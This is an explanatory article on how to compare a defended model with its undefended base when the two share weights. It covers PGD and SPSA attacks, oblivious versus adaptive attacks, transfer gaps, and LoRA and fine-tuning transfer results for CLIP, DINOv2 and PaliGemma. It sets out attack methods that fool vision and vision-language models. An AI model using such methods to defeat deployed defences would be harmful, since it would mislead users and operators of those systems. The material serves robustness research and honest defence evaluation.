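# How to compare a defended model with an undefended one when they share weights

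## What does it mean for a defended and an undefended model to share weights?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have proposed many defences to improve it. Some retrain the model, while others leave its weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged and add something, such as a step that cleans up the input, a detector or a small trained module. A developer who adds a defence of the second kind has two systems, one with the defence and one without, that share most or all of their weights. Attacking both systems and comparing their scores is the obvious and simple way to test the defence, but it is easy to get wrong.

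### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, roughly as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues define it in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In the standard illustration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by .007, a change about as large as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file. A person sees no difference, but the classifier, GoogLeNet, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

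Text can't be changed faintly in that way, since a word is either there or not, so attackers swap words instead. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that deletes each word of a sentence in turn to measure how much the model's score changes, then tries synonyms for the most influential words until the model's answer changes. In the film-review sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". A small recurrent network that classifies reviews as positive or negative gave the two versions opposite labels. TextFooler also cut the accuracy of BERT, a much larger pre-trained language model, on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% while changing about 14% of the words.

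Those sentences may not keep their meaning. A word swap that changes a human reader's answer proves nothing about the model. *Breaking BERT* (2025) gives the example of replacing "expensive" with "cheap", which changes the sentiment. Jin and colleagues checked for this, and their human raters gave original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time. But in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual word substitutions from four attacks of this family, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Both results can be true, because a review can stay negative even when the meaning of its wording changes considerably. Still, they suggest reading the text figures with more caution than the image figures.

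### Budgets and scores

Researchers limit attacks on images with a budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the attacker may make. They usually measure change with the L∞ norm, under which no single pixel value may change by more than ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses 8/255 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 4/255 for the larger ones of ImageNet, which are eight and four steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Such limits are chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every image the attacker can produce. Text attacks have no agreed equivalent. Jin and colleagues, for example, set a minimum similarity between the new sentence and the old one, as measured by another model.

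Two scores follow. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right for every change within the budget. For a model f and test inputs x₁ to xₙ with true labels y₁ to yₙ,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f,\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is the awkward part, because one bad δ anywhere in the budget is enough to lose the input, and nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So experimenters run an attack and count the survivors. If the attack breaks an input, that input is certainly lost. If it fails, a better attack might still have succeeded. The measured figure can therefore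 only be too high, never too low, and a clumsy attack makes any model look good.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's goal is met, but papers don't always say which inputs they include in the denominator. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 20 after it. The attack succeeded on 60 of those 80, a rate of 75%, but counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 80%. Jin and colleagues describe their rate as wrong predictions divided by adversarial examples, and report 95.8% against a model whose accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. Only the first method gives that number (80.8 over 84.3), so their denominator was presumably the sentences the model classified correctly before the attack. When an evaluation uses several attacks, Carlini and colleagues ask for results to be counted per input, so that the model is credited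 with an input only if every attack on it fails.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of the image figures come from an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for it as a general test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD uses the model's loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

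1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the loss grow.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in its direction.
4. Put any pixel that has left the budget back at the edge (this is the projection), and return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and θ for the weights,

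$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x^t}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

"PGD-10" is this loop repeated ten times. The calculation uses the true label y. The panda came from an earlier method, the fast gradient sign method, which uses the whole perturbation budget in one step. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only test.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones (networks trained on attacked images). Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence which changes the architecture may well stop the attack from working properly without making the model safer. Still,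 *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defences.

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute its gradients. One who has the weights and knows everything else about the model has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access doesn't know the model's insides, though the term covers quite different situations. TextFooler, for instance, can submit any sentence and receives the predicted label with a confidence score. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box attacks built without access to it. When two systems share weights, an attacker can have white-box access to one and hardly any access to the other.

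### Three degrees of sharing

The undefended model is the base model, f. The defended model, g, is the whole system under test, including both the base model and its defence. How much f and g share depends on the kind of defence. The examples below all start from the same f.

That f is CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its image encoder and text encoder on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar representations. CLIP can classify pictures given only the category names, with no further training, and many recent defences keep it frozen and build around it.

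A wrapper adds processing around the base model without changing its weights, so the undefended model f and the defended model g share all of them. The wrapper proposed in *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) makes ten noisy copies of the incoming image, passes them through CLIP's own image encoder and averages the results. It then moves the original image's representation towards that average and past it. A gate applies this correction only when the image's representation and predicted labels prove unstable under small disturbances. Otherwise, g returns what f would have returned, by construction. *ReACT-CLIP* compares its wrapper with seven earlier defences that also act only when an image arrives, six of them from 2025 or 2026.

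With adapters and added heads, the developer freezes the base model and trains a small set of new weights on top of it or beside it, so f and g share most of their weights but not all. Adversarial prompt tuning, for example, freezes both of CLIP's encoders and uses attacked images to train only a few artificial "words" in the text that describes each category. An image gets the same representation in g as in f, but CLIP compares it with different descriptions.

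A fine-tuned model shares only its starting weights with the original. FARE, one of the methods in Malik and colleagues' comparison, starts from CLIP's image encoder and continues training it on adversarial images, which may change any of the encoder's weights. The resulting g has the same architecture as f but is a different network, and the two differ even in their accuracy on clean images. Averaged over twelve datasets, clean accuracy is 66.52% for plain CLIP, 65.38% for the ReACT-CLIP wrapper and 54.41% for FARE.

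### Why researchers like the comparison

Two networks from separate training runs differ in more than the defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial training to a classifier of handwritten digits, they also enlarged the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network made more errors on clean digits than the smaller one (1.14% against 0.94%), so comparing the small plain network with the large defended one would mix the effect of the defence with the effect of size. Results also vary by chance. Of five runs of the final recipe that differed only in their random seeds, four had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%.

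When the defence is a wrapper, f and g share an architecture, training data and a training run, so any change in the output comes from the wrapper (or from random noise within it, if it uses any). An adapter adds new weights, which have their own small training run. In a fine-tuned descendant, the extra training is the defence, so its data and random seed are again possible explanations for a change in the output.

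The other advantage is that each test input can serve as its own control. In the clean accuracies above, ReACT-CLIP scores 1.14 percentage points lower than plain CLIP. The averages alone don't show whether the wrapper made roughly one answer in ninety wrong and corrected none, or made many wrong and corrected nearly as many. An experimenter who keeps both models' answers for every image can find out by counting the images in four groups: both models right, both wrong, made wrong by the defence, and corrected by it. The defence changes accuracy by the share corrected minus the share made wrong. The same count works on attacked images, provided that f and g receive the same ones.

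That proviso raises the question of where the attacked images come from. PGD needs a model to take gradients from, and with two models at hand there are two candidates. There are also two models to score. This gives four combinations, each with the same test inputs and the same budget:

| | Scored on f | Scored on g |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack built on f** | f→f, the baseline cell | f→g, the oblivious cell |
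| **Attack built on g** | g→f, the return cell | g→g, the adaptive cell |

An attacker builds an oblivious attack on the base model, ignoring the defence, and then applies it to the defended model. An adaptive attack is designed for the defended model as a whole. The transfer gap is the accuracy of g under the oblivious attack minus its accuracy under the adaptive attack. The clean accuracies of f and g belong next to the table because they are the baselines for its entries.

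Goodfellow and colleagues filled all four cells in 2014 for their digit classifiers, but their plain and adversarially trained networks came from separate training runs and shared no weights. The plain network's error rate was 89.4% under its own attack and 40.9% under the adversarially trained network's attack. The adversarially trained network's error rate was 19.6% under the plain network's attack and 17.9% under its own. Malik and colleagues' two models do share weights, but their main results fill only the top row because they build their attacks on frozen CLIP before the defence acts. With PGD-10 and a budget of 1/255, accuracy is 3.40% for f and 58.47% for g.

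## What does an attack built on the undefended model tell us about the defended one?

Malik and colleagues tested the ReACT-CLIP wrapper on images altered to fool plain CLIP alone. At an attack budget of 1/255, accuracy on these images was 55 points higher with the wrapper than without it. The wrapper may have made CLIP harder to fool, or the attack may have failed because it didn't target the wrapped system. One more measurement and a line of algebra can distinguish these explanations.

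### Splitting the reported gain

Write R(m, A) for the accuracy of model m under attack A. Let A_f be an attack built on the base model, and A_g an attack built on the defended model as a whole. The gain usually reported for a wrapper is R(g, A_f) − R(f, A_f). Add R(g, A_g), subtract it again, and that gain falls into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R(g,A_f)-R(f,A_f)}_{\text{reported gain}}=\underbrace{R(g,A_g)-R(f,A_f)}_{\text{real gain}}+\underbrace{R(g,A_f)-R(g,A_g)}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

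The real gain compares each model under an attack designed for that model, and the rest is the transfer gap.

Suppose f scores 3% under A_f, while g scores 58% under A_f and 6% under A_g. The reported gain is 58 − 3 = 55 points, but the real gain is only 6 − 3 = 3 points. The other 58 − 6 = 52 points are the transfer gap. These numbers are invented, though the 3% and the 58% resemble ReACT-CLIP's scores. The 6% doesn't come from any experiment on ReACT-CLIP.

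Without R(g, A_g), we can't tell how much of the difference in scores is a real gain. If f scores 3% and g scores 58% under A_f, the real gain could be as high as 55 points, if aiming the attack at g gives the attacker no advantage, or as low as −3, if an attack aimed at g fools it every time. A negative real gain would mean that the defence made the model easier to attack.

The transfer gap shouldn't be negative. Someone who knows about the defence can still use the old attack, so a competent A_g does at least as well against g as A_f does. If A_g does worse, the experimenter probably built it badly. Carlini and colleagues include in their checklist that transferred attacks should succeed less often than white-box ones.

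Even with all three measurements, the real gain is an estimate. If A_g is weak, R(g, A_g) is too high, so the real gain looks too large and the transfer gap looks too small. A weak attack on f would make the real gain look too small, but by at most three points when f is already down to 3%.

### Robustness and obscurity

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) consider defences that transform an image before passing it to an existing classifier. Experimenters commonly test such a defence by attacking the original classifier and running the resulting images through the defended one. The defended model can look robust in this test even if it has many adversarial examples, as long as they differ enough from the original's.

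They call the hidden part obscurity, which is the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack measures. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this becomes

$$\text{obscurity}(g,A)=R(g,A)-\text{robust accuracy}(g)$$

R(g, A_g) can't be lower than the robust accuracy, so the obscurity of g to A_f is at least as large as the transfer gap. The transfer gap is therefore a minimum for how much testing with the oblivious attack overstates the defence's robustness.

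We can think about obscurity before running anything by asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. More steps and more random starts should help a direct attack on g find them, but may not help an attack on f do so, because the extra computation makes A_f better at fooling f. Uesato and colleagues point out that even a perfect attack on one model might not fool another unless something guarantees that the two are similar, and they add that sharing weights isn't such a guarantee. In their cases, g has all of f's weights but applies a transformation first, so the classifier no longer receives the image that the attacker prepared.

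They tested this on five defences published in 2017. In the table, "original test" is their replication of each defence's original evaluation, and budgets are measured in the L∞ norm.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Model used to build the original attack | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | Undefended model | 15% | 0% |
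| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | Undefended model | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended model | 75% | at most 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 21 fixed versions of the defended model | 36% | at most 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Defended model | 47% | at most 47% |

JPEG compression is the simplest of these defenses. The defended system compresses each image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. It is also a real example with every term of the decomposition. Under an attack built on the undefended model, the undefended model scored 0% and the defended one scored 15%. Under an attack on the whole system, the defended model scored 0%. The real gain was therefore zero, and the transfer gap accounted for all 15 points of the reported gain.

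PGD can't take gradients through JPEG compression, so Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which nudges every pixel up or down at random, applies the opposite nudge, and compares the model's outputs to estimate which direction makes the model more likely to be wrong. Averaging over many random patterns gives a rough substitute for the gradient, but takes many more runs of the model. SPSA also defeated PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to adjust pixels towards more typical values.

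The denoiser is a neural network that cleans the image before the classifier receives it, so the two form one longer network, and ordinary PGD on that network was enough to reduce its accuracy from 75% to 0%. A defended model with 0% accuracy can't have a positive real gain, whatever the undefended model scored. This defence had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, whose builders had no access to the model and didn't know which defence they faced. Even that many oblivious attacks evidently couldn't replace one aimed at the defended model itself. Uesato and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment by Gu and Rigazio in which the real gain was apparently negative. Cleaning images of digits with a similar kind of network helped against an oblivious attack, but the combined system was more vulnerable than the original to a direct attack.

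The denoiser's original paper called its transferred attack "white-box". The label is easy to misread because the attacker had full access to f but none to the denoiser. Malik and colleagues use the term in the same way, but specify that their attacker is white-box only "with respect to the frozen encoder".

Random resizing and padding is different because the original attackers did take account of the defence. They attacked the average of the model's predictions over 21 fixed ways of resizing and padding the image, and the defended model still kept 36% accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues instead drew a new random resizing and padding at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to about 1%. So an attack can take some account of a defence and still be much weaker than a proper adaptive attack.

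Adversarial training serves as a check on the method, because it shows that SPSA doesn't break every defense. The original evaluation of adversarial training had already run PGD against the defended model, and Uesato and colleagues didn't expect to find much obscurity there. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA alone, slightly more than the 47% it kept under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

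However, they chose the other defences partly because they suspected obscurity, so the table isn't a fair sample of defences, even of those from 2017. It is evidence that a transfer gap can account for the entire reported gain, but not that it usually does. These are also all old image defences, so none of the figures can be applied to a current wrapper, and R(g, A_g) has to be measured for that wrapper itself.

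The same thing can happen when the defence only flags suspicious inputs. Uesato and colleagues used a generative model called PixelCNN to flag images that looked improbable. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial images built without regard to it. They then changed the attack to look for images that were both misclassified and probable under PixelCNN, and the detector caught none of them at the same threshold.

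### When a larger budget raises the score

We can sometimes see part of the problem from the oblivious scores alone. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can make any change allowed at 1/255. So if the measured accuracy rises, the score at the larger budget must be too high.

This is what happens with ReACT-CLIP. Malik and colleagues report accuracies of 58.99% at 1/255 and 64.25% at 16/255 under PGD-100 (100 steps instead of ten), averaged over nine datasets. Clean accuracy on those datasets is 64.59%, so a perturbation sixteen times larger barely seems to lower accuracy. But the attacks that lower accuracy to 58.99% at 1/255 are also allowed at 16/255, so robust accuracy at 16/255 can't be higher than that. Even without an adaptive attack, we can therefore tell that the score at 16/255 is too high by at least about 5 points, leaving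 aside small fluctuations from the wrapper's random noise.

Malik and colleagues attribute the lower score at the smallest budget to the gate, which sometimes misses weakly attacked images because they look more like clean ones. In their PGD-10 tests, the gate recognised 93.24% of attacked images at 1/255 and all of them at 16/255. This explanation seems reasonable, but it also suggests that an informed attacker would use less of the budget to stay under the gate's threshold, which an attacker working only from plain CLIP has no reason to do.

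Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that attack success rises with the budget, and treat any fall as a sign that the attack is likely flawed. Malik and colleagues apply a similar rule while criticising how earlier CLIP defences were scored, arguing that a genuine defence can't become more accurate as the attack grows stronger. Their own scores at 1/255 and 16/255 also break that rule, though less dramatically. Running the same oblivious attack for more steps wouldn't fix this, and neither does AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks they also ran, because they aimed every attack in it at frozen CLIP.

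### Using the base model's attacks properly

Attacks on f are still useful. Any image within the budget that fools g counts against g, wherever it came from, so R(g, A_f) is an upper limit on the robust accuracy of g. If it is low, the defence has failed and the experimenter can stop. The robust accuracy of g could still be much lower than a high R(g, A_f).

Carlini and colleagues recommend transferred attacks because some defences cause gradient masking, where the gradients are zero or point in useless directions. PGD run directly on such a model gets stuck, which makes the model look robust. An attacker can instead build the images on the base model, whose gradients are usable, and then check whether they also fool g. A_f can then do better than a clumsy attempt at A_g, and comparing the two shows that A_g was done badly.

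They advise building the attack on a model that is as similar as possible to the defended one and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to a baseline, they suggest trying the baseline. For a wrapper, f is an obvious choice because g uses only f's weights. The choice is less obvious for adapters and fine-tuned descendants. They also suggest attacking an adversarially trained model, or several models at once, and making images that the source model gets wrong with high confidence.

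Defensive distillation trains one network, then trains a second network of the same size using the first one's output probabilities as labels. It divides the scores that go into the final probability calculation by a constant during training, but not at test time. The second network's scores then become enormous, so its output probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and its gradients round to zero. Largely because of this high confidence, earlier attacks that had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks succeeded 0.5% of the time on distilled ones.

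Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, broke the defence directly with better attacks, and then broke it again by transfer. They attacked an ordinary network but didn't stop as soon as its answer changed. They kept going until the wrong class led every other class by a margin κ (kappa) in the network's raw scores. In symbols, for a target class t and scores Z, their attack tries to reduce

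$$\max\left(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\right)$$

With κ = 0, the attack meets its objective once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ requires the target class to lead by a wider margin.

Carlini and Wagner first tested whether attacks carried over between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of a dataset of handwritten digits. The share that did rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. An evaluator who had stopped at κ = 20 would have found that distillation blocked some attacks that worked between ordinary networks, and might have concluded that it offered real protection.

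This result may not carry over to models that share weights, for two reasons. Distillation trains a new network, so the ordinary and distilled networks here had no weights in common. The attack also had no fixed budget for the size of the change. It looked for a small change that achieved the required margin, so a higher κ generally means a larger change, and κ = 40 may be out of reach under a tight budget. Still, the experiment shows how much a transfer test depends on the strength of the attack, since a defence that withstands images that barely fool f may fail against images that fool f thoroughly.

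### Attackers who don't know about the defence

So far we have treated an oblivious attack as a poor measure of what an informed attacker could do. Malik and colleagues defend it as realistic, because CLIP's weights are public and a company or private user may add a defence without telling anyone. Their attacker has CLIP's weights, the category names and the text templates, but doesn't know whether there is a defence, let alone its noise levels or the gate's threshold. They call this the established setting for such defences and name six earlier ones that they say use it.

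An attacker who targets only the undefended model is plausible. Malik and colleagues note that many systems reuse CLIP's image encoder, so one altered image may affect several of them. Somebody could prepare images against plain CLIP and release them in the hope of affecting systems built on it. An unusual defence might protect a user quite well against those images, and R(g, A_f) measures that protection directly. There is no transfer gap to subtract if the attacker never aims at g.

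Malik and colleagues add that the ignorance is mutual, since the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget either. This is a weaker point. Not knowing the budget does make the defender's job harder, and ReACT-CLIP deserves credit for facing every budget with one fixed configuration. But that doesn't justify assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defense, an assumption that makes the defender's job easier.

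Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to adversarial defences. They see "no justification" for studying an oblivious attacker, one who is unaware of the defence, and regard beating such an attacker as the bare minimum.

The principle does allow secrets, such as cryptographic keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

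The existence of a wrapper is a poor secret because it is hard to replace and easy to discover. If attackers learn that a service uses ReACT-CLIP, the service can't generate a new defence the way it could generate a new key. Shared weights make the wrapper easier to detect, because an attacker can run the same images through the service and a copy of CLIP on a laptop, then look for disagreements (though these may come from some other change to the service). Malik and colleagues have published the code and settings, so the only secret left is whether a particular user has installed the defence. That might stay secret for a while if few people use the defence, but it becomes less likely as more people adopt it.

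*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured something close to how much this kind of secrecy helps, using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. In each test, the attacker built adversarial images on one model, called the surrogate, and used them against other models, called targets. Surrogates and targets could each be defended or undefended. The attacks used the same perturbation budgets as RobustBench.

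Attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from undefended surrogates lowered average accuracy by 4.61 points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 3.67 and about 8 points. The defended surrogate's robustness seemed to matter little, as did its using a different defence from the target. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, the nine attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 71 points when built on undefended surrogates and about 21 points when built on a moderately robust defended one.

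An attacker who wrongly assumes that there is no defence does 12 or 13 points worse on CIFAR-10. That figure overstates the benefit of hiding a defence, because an attacker who hasn't been told about it can still guess. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to work out what happens when both sides choose sensibly, first with the defender's choice hidden and then with it public. Making the choice public helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

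One of their CIFAR-10 games shows why the value is so small. With an attack called VNI-FGSM, these are the targets' error rates:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| **Defended surrogate** | 29.82% | 29.47% |

The defender makes fewer errors with a defended model, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The attacker can work this out and so builds the attack on a defended surrogate, even without being told which model is in use. Hiding the choice of model helps only when the defender has a reason to vary it. In the corresponding ImageNet game, the defender does best by leaving the model undefended about a fifth of the time, and hiding the choice saves 0.34 points.

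These numbers can't be transferred directly to f and g, because Fenaux and colleagues' surrogates and targets are separate models, whereas a base model and its wrapped version share weights. Their attacker also lacks only the knowledge of whether the target has any defence, while ReACT-CLIP's attacker knows nothing of the design, so hiding the design could help the defender by more than a point. Their experiments do, however, distinguish an attacker who lacks information from one who never considers that there might be a defence. The oblivious setting assumes the second kind of attacker, and most of the measured benefit depended on that assumption.

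### Which claim goes with which attacker

An experimenter who has only R(f, A_f) and R(g, A_f) can claim that attacks prepared against the base model work less well on the defended one. The experimenter also needs to state the attack, the budget and that the attacker didn't know about the defense. For ReACT-CLIP, the claim would be that PGD-10 images made from plain CLIP at 1/255 fool the wrapped model far less often than they fool plain CLIP. This is useful to someone worried about altered images that circulate because CLIP is popular. It stops being useful once attackers take the wrapper into account, and it isn't an estimate of how robust the wrapped model is.

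If the attacker suspects a defence but can't obtain g, attacks built on f alone no longer represent the threat. The experimenter should also build attacks on other defended models, as Fenaux and colleagues did, and count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. The claim then covers attackers who make an educated guess about the defence, but only to the extent that the chosen substitutes resemble what they would try.

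Claiming that the defence makes the model more robust, or measuring the real gain, requires R(g, A_g), with an attacker who knows everything except secrets that meet the two conditions above. A good result against this attacker also covers less informed ones, but not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't refute its stated claim, even if it shows that the defence has limited practical use. So an adaptive attack that took ReACT-CLIP down to 6% would not refute the claim about oblivious attackers, but it would rule out describing the 55 points as robustness.

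## How far do attacks carry over when only part of the weights is shared?

Adapters and fine-tuned descendants, unlike wrappers, change some of the weights that the attacker worked with, so an attack built on the base model may fail against them for reasons unrelated to robustness. The measurements don't support the idea that attacks carry over in proportion to the weights two models share. Nearly every attack succeeded against the adapters in one experiment, while none succeeded against adapters of the same kind and size in another.

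### Shared features and small corrections

An image encoder turns a picture into a representation through a series of layers, each using the output of the one before. If two models share their early layers, an image that disrupts those layers passes a corrupted representation to the later layers of both. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) froze an encoder called DINOv2 and trained two small heads on it, one to classify photographs and one to label each pixel by the kind of object it belongs to. An attack aimed only at the pixel-labelling head cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 40.6%. Another attack used neither head and instead pushed the encoder's representation of the image away from the original. It cut classification accuracy to 0.1% and the pixel-labelling score from 81.4 to 11.6.

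The same approach worked on PaliGemma, which joins an image encoder to a language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder without running the language model. PaliGemma captioned one original photograph "Three dogs on leashes sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant." When given the altered version, it described a cat eating a dead mouse on a table.

Those heads sit on top of an unchanged encoder. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular kind of adapter, changes the encoder's own calculations. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it:

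$$W'=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\;A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank r of 8, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, though the correction can still change every entry of W′. The developer can also merge the adapter by permanently adding BA to W. The merged model gives the same outputs as the base model with its adapter, apart from rounding, so attacks should carry over equally well to both. Counting identical numbers in the weight files would wrongly make the merged model look less closely related to the base than the unmerged one.

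Whether such a correction stops an attack depends on how thoroughly the attack fooled the base model. Let m_f(x′) be the score that f gives the correct answer for an attacked input x′, minus its highest score for any wrong answer. The base model errs when this margin is negative. Let c(x′) be the amount by which the new weights change the margin. The attack carries over to g when

$$m_g(x')=m_f(x')+c(x')<0$$

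If the attacker stopped as soon as f made a mistake, m_f is barely below zero and a small positive c undoes the attack. Such an input depends on the exact values of f's weights. If the attack severely distorted the shared features, m_f is probably far below zero and c would have to be large. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that more confident attacks carried over better. It also means an adapter with few trained weights can still have a large effect on the inputs that matter, especially if the developer trained it for that purpose.

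### Adapted and fine-tuned image models

Pulfer and colleagues trained two versions of each of three image encoders to classify ImageNet photographs, one with a rank-8 LoRA adapter and one by full fine-tuning. They then attacked the original encoders and tested the resulting images on the new versions, measuring accuracy on ten easily distinguished categories. Across two kinds of attack, accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 9.9% for the originals, from 5.0% to 15.6% for the LoRA versions, and from 75.7% to 92.4% for the fully fine-tuned versions.

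The fully fine-tuned models were ordinary classifiers, trained without any attempt at robustness, whose weights had moved away from those the attacker used. If a developer had fine-tuned one of them with a defence and tested it only against attacks on the original encoder, they could have credited the defence with a 92% score that ordinary training also produces. Pulfer and colleagues don't report attacks aimed at the fine-tuned models, so the size of the transfer gap is unknown, but it could account for most of the score.

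Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably block attacks either. In the earlier *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) adapted encoders from three pre-training methods to ten other datasets. Under attacks built on the original encoders, the fully fine-tuned models misclassified 93.11% of test images on average, and the LoRA versions 95.22%. The two papers report opposite results for one of the pre-training methods, MAE. Pulfer and colleagues' fully fine-tuned MAE model kept 87.3% accuracy under their head-free attack, while Zheng and colleagues' model kept only about 5% under theirs.

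The choice of layer may explain much of this. Pulfer and colleagues disturbed the encoder's final representation, whereas Zheng and colleagues searched for the layers that were easiest to disturb, which for MAE were the first three. With the same budget, an older method that attacked MAE's eighth layer fooled the fully fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model on 33% of images, while Zheng and colleagues' attack fooled it on 90%. The two methods also measured disturbance differently, so layer choice may not account for the whole difference. Zheng and colleagues also allowed slightly larger changes than Pulfer and colleagues did, 10/255 against 8/255.

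They also describe LoRA as more vulnerable than full fine-tuning to attacks from the base model, with a success rate "almost 10% higher". That figure comes from one case where the base model had already gone through adversarial training and attacks succeeded much less often. With ordinary base models, the average difference was about two percentage points, and LoRA was slightly less vulnerable for one of the three pre-training methods. A weaker attack, which adds the same pattern to every image, succeeded on 50.72% of images for full fine-tuning and 63.22% for LoRA. The stronger attack probably left too few correct answers for a large difference to show.

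In all of these experiments, the attacks were built on the base model and tested on its descendants. Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, also ran attacks in the other direction. They adapted one frozen image encoder to 19 tasks in five ways. A linear probe trains only a final classifier, so it is the closest of the five to an undefended base model. Prompt tuning adds trained tokens to the encoder's input, serial and parallel adapters insert small trained layers, and the fifth is LoRA. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Each column is a model under test, and each row below the first is the model used to build the attack.

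| Attack built on | Linear probe | Prompt tuning | Serial adapter | Parallel adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.3 | 59.5 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Linear probe | 23.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 53.1 |
| Prompt tuning | 29.9 | 25.3 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 53.0 |
| Serial adapter | 36.7 | 43.3 | 31.3 | 40.7 | 49.1 |
| Parallel adapter | 32.3 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| LoRA | 37.3 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 32.0 |

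Every model does worst against the attack built on itself. LoRA loses about 15 points to the linear probe's attack, roughly two-fifths of the 36 it loses to its own. The linear probe loses 19 points to LoRA's attack, more than half of the 33 it loses to its own. The serial and parallel adapters, which have similar designs, are more vulnerable to each other's attacks than to attacks built on the other methods.

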